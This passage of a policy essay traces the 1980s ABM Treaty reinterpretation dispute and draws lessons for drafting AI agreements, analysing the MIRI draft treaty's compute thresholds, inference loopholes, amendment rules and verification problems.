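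Sofaer's new report, some 300 pages long, reached Congress in May. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*, he found the text open to three plausible readings: the narrow one, the broad one, and a still broader one that would allow even the deployment of new technologies. He defended the broad one. He now accepted that some of Nixon's officials had implied that the narrow reading was correct, but argued that they had misled the Senate. Nunn answered with a further analysis, which fills 24 pages of the Congressional Record for 20 May.

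If Sofaer was right, the Senate had consented to a stricter treaty than the one the Soviet Union had accepted, and the United States would be observing limits that the Soviet Union could ignore. The strongest point in favour of his position is that a constitutional rule protecting the Senate does not bind the Soviet Union. But this point depends on his account of the negotiations, which the notes from 1971 contradict on the mobile ban. His study of subsequent practice, the last of the three parts, did not appear until that September. Three of the treaty's negotiators said it contained distortions and conjectures, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nunn's shadow looms over Reagan arms plans*.

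### Control through the budget

Nunn and Carl Levin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, added a provision to the annual defence authorisation bill that barred the Pentagon from spending money on SDI tests outside the narrow interpretation unless Congress approved. Tests in space were expensive and could not go ahead without an appropriation, so senators could block them without winning the constitutional argument or persuading the administration that it had misread the treaty.

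Reagan threatened a veto, and Senate Republicans held the bill up for months. Nunn then vowed to block action on Robert Bork's Supreme Court nomination until they relented. The Christian Science Monitor reported that they did so at the White House's request. The Senate adopted the limit in mid-September, which the Los Angeles Times (1987) called a major setback for Reagan. A modified version became law late that year. Congress passed similar language each year for the next few years, with much less controversy.

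The weakness of this method is that Congress has to renew a spending limit. The limit also left the broad interpretation in place as the government's legal position. A later Congress that favoured SDI could have let the limit lapse, leaving the president free to order the tests.

### The condition on the INF Treaty

Senators got a chance to make a more lasting rule when Reagan needed their consent to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, a US–Soviet agreement to eliminate a class of ground-launched missiles. The Foreign Relations Committee had warned in September 1987 that the ABM dispute could affect such a treaty, according to the Associated Press' *Report opposes treaty reinterpretation to allow for expanded ‘Star Wars’ testing*. If explanations given at hearings did not bind the president, and secret records could later override them, senators would need to read those records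 before approving a treaty. One senator, writing in The New York Review of Books, thought that relying on secret records in the ABM dispute had "resolved nothing". He predicted that the INF Treaty would fail unless his colleagues agreed to keep such records out of the debate over its meaning.

When the Senate consented to the INF Treaty in May 1988, it attached a condition that Joseph Biden had proposed and Robert Byrd, the majority leader, had redrafted. The condition required the United States to interpret the treaty according to the "common understanding" that the president and the Senate shared at the time of consent. Evidence of that understanding would come first from the treaty's text and the Senate's resolution, and then from what the executive had said about the treaty during the hearings. The government could adopt a different interpretation only if the Senate consented to a new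 treaty or protocol, or if a statute was enacted.

Biden denied that the statute option was meant to let simple majorities in both houses amend a treaty, though it could look that way. In a 1997 Senate debate, printed in the Congressional Record, he said he had never thought ordinary legislation would be enough to approve an amendment.

Arlen Specter, a Republican from Pennsylvania, led the opposition. He offered an amendment restating the administration's strict criteria for when the ratification record binds a president. The Senate defeated it 67 to 30 and rejected his second amendment 64 to 33. Specter called the outcome an "annihilation" of international law on treaty interpretation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*. He objected that the condition let one government's internal discussions decide the meaning of a treaty made by two. However, the condition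 put the text first and restrained only the United States.

The condition's reach was also disputed. Democrats insisted during the debate that the language applied only to the INF Treaty, while an opponent saw it as an attempt to set rules for all treaties. Reagan ratified the INF Treaty but did not accept the principle. In a message of 10 June 1988 (Reagan Library, 1988), he wrote that no such condition could change the division of powers under the Constitution. He added that he did not expect the disagreement to affect the treaty in practice.

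### The allies and the Soviet Union

Neither Moscow nor the NATO allies had a formal say in Washington's decision, but both could create problems for the administration if it adopted the broad interpretation. Many European governments opposed it, and two conservative leaders on whom Reagan relied, Britain's Margaret Thatcher and West Germany's Helmut Kohl, strongly criticized it. Before the February meeting, White House staff warned Reagan that a change might affect allied participation in SDI and add to the pressure on both leaders at home.

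The Soviet Union had more leverage because the two governments were negotiating the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which would cut long-range nuclear weapons. By the late 1980s, Moscow refused to limit offensive weapons unless Washington respected the limits on defences. In 1972 it was the United States that had tied limits on defences to limits on offensive weapons. *The Reagan Administration Posture Toward the ABM Treaty* (Hildreth, 1987) quotes Gerard Smith's formal statement that a failure to agree on fuller limits for offensive weapons within five years could be grounds for American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

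At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev failed to agree on deep cuts because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI to the laboratory for ten years. That limit would have been stricter than the narrow interpretation of the treaty, which allows some experiments in space, so the proposal does not show whether Gorbachev thought the treaty allowed testing a complete weapon there. The Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* therefore goes too far in treating the proposal as an implicit concession that the existing treaty would not stop SDI.

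The Soviet Union refused to sign START without settling the ABM question until September 1989, when it dropped that condition. It still warned that American tests beyond what the narrow interpretation allowed would be grounds for leaving START. The two sides did not sign until July 1991, so the ABM dispute cannot account for the whole delay, but it was a major obstacle for nearly four years.

The dispute also threatened to undermine the main American complaint about Soviet compliance, which concerned the Krasnoyarsk radar. Moscow described it as a space-tracking radar, and Agreed Statement F allowed large radars for that purpose and did not explicitly restrict where they could be built. Nitze had this statement in mind in October 1985 when he warned against adopting the Soviet method of reading one Agreed Statement by itself.

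Two weeks after the White House meeting, the Senate voted 93 to 2 to call the radar "a clear violation" of the treaty, in a resolution that Reagan quoted in a message (Reagan Library, 1987). The damage that Nitze feared did not happen. In 1989 the Soviet Union promised to dismantle the radar, and its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it violated the treaty. But the United States had by then followed the narrow interpretation in practice for four years, so nobody found out how much a test in space under the broad interpretation would have weakened the complaint.

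### What the narrow interpretation cost SDI

Shultz complained in 1987 that the United States was "tying our hands while our adversary's hands are not tied at all". At the February meeting Weinberger called it "silly" to design a test as a near miss. White House staff had told Reagan that all his advisers expected the broad interpretation to make the programme cheaper and faster, with less technical risk. Under that interpretation, engineers could test sensors and weapons together at full capability, without weakening each device until it clearly could not replace an ABM component.

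Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist who later became secretary of defense, carried out a classified study of the planned tests under contract to the Reagan administration. He found that, within the narrow interpretation, the programme could address all the outstanding technical issues then identified as bearing on SDI's feasibility. The main doubts about lasers in space concerned their cost and vulnerability to attack, which a full-scale test in orbit would not have resolved soon.

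These claims are compatible, because Carter was asking whether scientists could find out if the technology might work, while Weinberger was thinking about a later decision to build it. Adelman compared making that decision without testing the whole system to buying a car whose parts had all passed their tests but which nobody had assembled and driven. A future president would probably want a test of the whole system before abandoning the treaty to deploy it, and the narrow interpretation ruled out such tests for weapons in space.

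There is little evidence that the narrow interpretation was already holding SDI back in 1987. Reagan had ordered the Pentagon to report every quarter on the opportunities it was losing, but by February 1987 he had received no reports. His staff had asked in several ways how soon the programme would need a test that the narrow interpretation blocked, and got "fairly general answers". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the chiefs did not know enough to decide on any deployment in 1993. The weapon closest to being ready was a rocket designed to collide with its target, which might have been illegal in space under either interpretation.

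### From Bush to withdrawal

George H. W. Bush's administration did not settle the question. Before taking office, Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, had called the reinterpretation "unbefitting the United States", while Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, supported it. After months of review the administration reaffirmed the broad interpretation, but Congress kept its limit on testing.

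The Clinton administration reversed the legal position in July 1993, telling the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the narrow interpretation was correct and applied regardless of the technology. Republicans and Democrats then swapped sides in the argument over the Senate's role. Clinton wanted two new agreements, one to make several successor states parties to the treaty in place of the Soviet Union and one to distinguish ABM systems from defences against shorter-range missiles. In late 1996 his administration told Congress that it intended to put them into effect without the Senate's consent. Spring (1997), in *The Senate Should Block the White House's End Run*, objected that the agreements changed the treaty and therefore needed consent. The Heritage Foundation published his paper, ten years after publishing Holmes and Weinrod's case for the broad interpretation. American officials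 signed the agreements in September 1997, but Clinton never sent them to the Senate, and they did not take effect.

George W. Bush wanted a national missile defence and withdrew from the treaty rather than reinterpret it to allow one. On 13 December 2001 he gave Russia six months' notice under Article XV, without asking the Senate to vote. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 agreement to further reduce long-range nuclear weapons.

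## Writing AI agreements that survive new technology

Researchers working on AI agreements have borrowed heavily from nuclear arms control, but two recent surveys don't discuss the reinterpretation dispute, so applying the events of 1985–87 to AI is mostly inference. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It discusses the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the INF Treaty and START, but not the ABM Treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) examines how the ABM Treaty could end, and describes it in passing as limiting "both existing and future technology". Sofaer would have agreed that the treaty limited the deployment of future technology, but not that it limited testing in space.

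### Function, list or number

Drafters can define what an agreement limits by function, by a list of technologies, or by a measured threshold. The ABM Treaty used all three. It defined an ABM system by its function, listed the component technologies after the words "currently consisting of", and set a cap on large radars.

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also combines them. MIRI is a non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the text, with notes on each article. The 17 November 2025 version has fifteen articles, and the agreement would begin with the United States and China.

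A functional definition can cover technology that nobody has invented yet, which is how the narrow interpretation reached lasers. But someone has to judge whether a device performs the function. Physicists could estimate how bright a laser had to be to destroy a missile, but nobody can confidently predict what an AI model will be able to do before training it. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities, and said they limited computation instead because of this unpredictability. Finke suggests restricting systems by function, such as those that can replicate themselves or carry out cyberattacks at a given level of skill. Such a limit might never need loosening, because it applies directly to the dangerous capability, but Finke concedes that nobody has specified levels of capability that would withstand deliberate gaming.

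Lists are easier to apply but go out of date sooner. Scher and colleagues warn that a treaty banning only machine learning might push researchers towards other kinds of AI. Their draft therefore restricts larger training runs to a list of permitted techniques. In 1985 the Reagan administration treated technologies missing from the ABM Treaty's list as free to test in space. Under the draft's approach, a technique missing from the list would be barred from larger training runs until it was approved. The drawback is that harmless new methods would have to wait too.

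A threshold is precise, but it measures a proxy for the danger, and the relation between the two can change. The draft sets its threshold in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic a computer does to train a model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. The brightness limits that analysts proposed for lasers in 1990 were at least 100,000 times below the brightness of a useful weapon, and the physics of destroying a missile does not change from year to year. If a FLOP threshold began with the same margin, algorithmic progress at that rate would eliminate it in about ten and a half years. It could happen sooner, because progress is uneven. By the same estimate, one invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

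### Could a party escape the MIRI draft?

Article I of the draft forbids developing superintelligence "by any means". Article II defines superintelligence by function, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP. Post-training means further training of an existing model, including any model that a party trained before the agreement. Runs above 10²² FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

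These thresholds apply only to a "training run", which the draft defines as a process that optimises an AI's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. But a developer can improve a model's performance without changing its parameters. The model can spend longer on each problem, or many copies can check one another's work. Engineers can also write software that gives the model tools, a memory and a way to divide up long tasks.

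Suppose a party does all this with a powerful model from before the agreement, using 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that is the draft's unit of computing capacity. At half their rated speed, these chips would perform 10²⁴ operations in under six hours. Article IV would count none of those operations, because the model's parameters don't change.

The party's lawyers could argue much as Sofaer did, using the specific provisions to narrow the general one. They would find some support in the text:

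- Article I bans activities that advance towards superintelligence "as described in this Agreement", and the articles that describe them are mostly about training, chips and research.
- Article II presumes that an unauthorised project aims at superintelligence if it breaks the limits in Article IV, which suggests that there is no such presumption for a project that keeps to them.
- Article VII refers to "permitted inference", inference being the ordinary running of a trained model.
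- Another definition in Article II excludes methods that leave the parameters alone, "such as prompting", though none of the operative articles uses the defined term.

This argument fails for superintelligence itself, because "by any means" is much clearer than "currently consisting of" and covers a fixed model with clever software as well as a newly trained one. But nobody could safely test whether a system met the definition, so in practice the draft's protection comes from its limits on earlier steps, where the argument is stronger.

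Even with chip monitoring, lawyers would still argue about what the agreement prohibits. The draft puts every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into declared facilities, so inspectors would probably notice 100,000 chips running an old model. But the stated aim of inspection is to prevent "prohibited activities, such as large-scale AI training". One suggested method is to connect chips with low-bandwidth cables, which makes training impractical but doesn't restrict inference. The draft's international agency can also limit the chips' speed, or have them switched off if it cannot verify what they are doing, but these powers too exist to stop prohibited uses.

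The research limits in Article VIII come closer to closing the gap. They apply to research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) in any branch of AI, and the word "includes" shows that the examples are not a complete list. The example about algorithms mentions only training methods, but the notes add advances in inference. New software around a model would therefore probably count if it brought a large enough gain. A decision to spend more computation on a known method is harder to describe as research. The notes have no legal force of their own. Unless the parties adopted them as agreed statements, they would probably carry less weight than the ABM negotiating record, since no government took part in writing them.

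Another version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is weaker on this point. This version, published on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book, ties its main research limit to the definition that excludes prompting. The exclusion therefore has a practical effect, and a party could rely on it directly.

Judging by Nitze's test with the Galosh missile, Washington would surely object if China made the argument. But American companies would resist the strict reading, because every commercial AI service runs on inference. Drafters would do better to settle the point in advance, for example by stating that the training thresholds do not narrow Article I and that the research limits cover gains from a fixed model.

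Scher and colleagues acknowledge most of the problem. They write that their framework focuses on training, that controls on inference would be more invasive, and that a shift towards using more computation for inference could undermine the plan. They thought the omission was acceptable partly because the models of August 2025 did not clearly seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence through inference alone. Models have become much more capable since then.

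The thresholds also have a more ordinary loophole, because they apply to each run separately and the draft has no rule for adding successive runs together. Ten post-training runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP would each stay under the limit but together give an old model nine times the permitted amount. Inspectors from either country could refuse to approve such runs, but the draft does not require them to.

### Changing the limits

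Under the ABM Treaty, both governments had to consent to any change. The draft instead makes a Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, responsible for keeping the definitions current. An Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, oversees the body.

| Text | Changing a technical limit | Amending the agreement | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Both governments must agree | Both governments must agree | Six months' notice |
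| Scher and colleagues | In an emergency, the Director-General alone for 30 days; after that, each council member has a veto | All council members must agree | Twelve months' notice; the departing state gives up or disables its large chip clusters |
| If Anyone Builds It | In an emergency, the Director-General alone for 30 days; after that, a majority of a 15-member council decides | Any party can block it | As above |

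The Director-General can use the emergency power to change FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research when "inaction poses a security risk". If engineers discovered a much more efficient training method, the Director-General could lower the 10²⁴ FLOP limit the same day. After thirty days the old limit would return unless the council approved the new one, and either country could block approval. A government that had just gained an advantage from the discovery could therefore bring back the old limit after a month.

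It is doubtful whether the emergency power covers inference. The draft defines FLOP as a measure of training, so an emergency cap on computation at run time would itself depend on a generous reading. The Director-General could widen the research limits at once, but redefining a "training run" would have to go through the ordinary procedure. The text is unclear about how that procedure works, because Article III has the technical body propose changes, whereas Article XIV lets it make them, subject to veto. MIRI's *Summary* seems to adopt the second reading. The difference matters because a change that stands until someone vetoes it is much easier to make than one that needs everyone's approval.

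A body that can tighten a limit can usually loosen it as well. The emergency clause does not restrict the Director-General to tightening, and a government could claim that a rival outside the agreement made a higher limit urgent. Scher and colleagues rely on the veto to protect the agreement from pressure to weaken it, but the same veto can block the tightening of an outdated limit. One possible remedy is to let an emergency tightening last until the council agrees to lift it, but require agreement before any loosening. That would give one official great power over a commercially valuable technology, and governments might refuse to join.

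Fixed wording also has drawbacks. Some models already in public use by 2025 took more computation to train than the 10²⁴ limit, and better safety methods might one day justify raising it. The draft allows exceptions for medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety testing, and requires a review conference every three years. Its technical body can also test new models to see whether the thresholds still make sense. This power covers models from training declared under the agreement, but it is unclear whether it covers older models, which may be stronger.

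A treaty's withdrawal terms affect how tempting it is to reinterpret the treaty. George W. Bush could withdraw from the ABM Treaty on six months' notice, so he did not need to reinterpret it. Under the MIRI draft, a state that withdrew would lose its chips and could face attack if it resumed prohibited work. Few governments would openly withdraw on those terms, so more of them would presumably look for a reading of the text that allowed the work.

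Finke proposes a gentler arrangement. The agreement would last five years while a new organisation worked out when the computing limit could safely rise. If the parties could not agree on the organisation's conditions for raising it, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could leave on four months' notice, a period based on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far. The expiry date would give dissatisfied governments a regular chance to renegotiate, though Finke notes that developers could spend the term preparing to race once the agreement expired. A short term might also weaken the case for reading definitions broadly. Karpov thought that "currently" suited the ABM Treaty because the treaty had no end date, so a party to a five-year agreement could say that its drafters had only existing technology in mind.

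### Measuring the model instead

Another kind of threshold would be based on measurements of the finished model. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported on 23 November that Jakub Pachocki had proposed shared limits, with perplexity as the common metric. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. To calculate it, one averages the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, reverses the sign and takes the exponential. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would score lower. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) added that the limits might depend only partly on this measure.

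A week later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on rival companies to agree on such limits (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Companies would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold. The limits would concern how capable AI becomes relative to people, and could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This could lead to disputes, since a company might argue that AI assistants had made people more capable and that the limit should therefore rise.

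Perplexity has a clear advantage over FLOP because it captures the improvement when a new algorithm produces a better predictor with less computation. But it measures only how well a model predicts text. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, can make the model better at a task without making it better at predicting text.

A company could meet a perplexity limit and still improve its model in ways the score does not register. The ABM Treaty had a similar weakness with infrared sensors, which could do the work of large radars without a large antenna to measure. A perplexity limit would also leave open the loophole in the MIRI draft, because extra computation at run time and new software do not change a fixed model's perplexity. The companies would also have to agree on the test text and on how to compare models that divide text into pieces differently.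 A perplexity threshold might still be useful as a trigger for consultation, alongside tests of what the whole system can do.

### Who would hold the parties to it

In 1987 senators could quote what officials had told them about lasers fifteen years earlier. If a president made an AI pact as an executive agreement, without asking the Senate for consent, there might be no such hearings, and a later president could reinterpret the pact without contradicting any public testimony. The Senate also couldn't attach a condition to its consent, as it did with the INF Treaty. Congress could create a record by holding hearings and approving the agreement through ordinary legislation, as it did for the 1972 agreement on offensive missiles.

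The limit on SDI funding would be hard to repeat, because a company training or running a model with its own money needs no appropriation. Congress could regulate the company instead, but a president who favoured the new reading could veto the bill.

A declaration contains even less to enforce. If governments and companies promised to allow outside testing of their models where appropriate, but set no deadlines or common limits, each signatory would decide for itself what was appropriate, just as Reagan's 1985 directive left him to decide when it was "appropriate" to negotiate with Moscow.

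Employees may be the best witnesses to the original meaning of an agreement among companies. Eight members of the American ABM delegation publicly rejected the broad interpretation, and engineers could likewise reject a company's new reading of its promise. Some employees have already shown an interest in limits on AI development. More than 1,200 people at leading AI companies, including Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Engineers who spoke out against a new reading would need protection from dismissal and from confidentiality agreements. The MIRI draft includes these protections for people who report violations, but a company could claim that its new interpretation was not a violation.

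Even the MIRI draft has no independent judge. Its Executive Council decides by consensus whether a party has broken the agreement, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The stakes would also be higher than in 1985, because Article XII allows parties to take military action, as a last resort, against work aimed at superintelligence in violation of the agreement. Two governments that read "training run" differently could therefore disagree about whether an attack was lawful.

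### Where the comparison is weak

ABM interceptors had no civilian use, so a strict reading of the treaty restricted little American work outside SDI. AI is a general-purpose technology, so a strict reading of an AI agreement could restrict hospitals, software companies and scientific laboratories. More people would have a reason to contest each definition, some of them rightly. Hatz also lists the leading role of private companies, disagreement about the risks, and the speed of change as reasons why nuclear models may not transfer to AI. But she argues that a comparison can still be useful as a warning, and the ABM dispute is more useful as a warning than as a template.

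A more serious difference is that AI experiments are easier to hide. An interception in orbit is expensive and visible from other countries, so the Reagan administration had to defend its reading of the treaty before acting on it. An experiment with a fixed model takes place inside a data centre and may look like ordinary customer traffic. A government or company could privately adopt a broad interpretation and act on it for months before anyone else knew.

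Verification research offers some hope. Hatz summarises a 2023 study by Mauricio Baker, which found that verifying AI agreements might be no harder than the nuclear inspections already achieved, provided that governments focus on chips and prepare the methods early. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100s, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to locate. Determining how the chips are used is harder than finding them. Inspectors can tell training from inference partly because training, with the algorithms of 2025, needs much faster connections between chips. They have no comparable physical sign to distinguish harmless uses of inference from dangerous ones.
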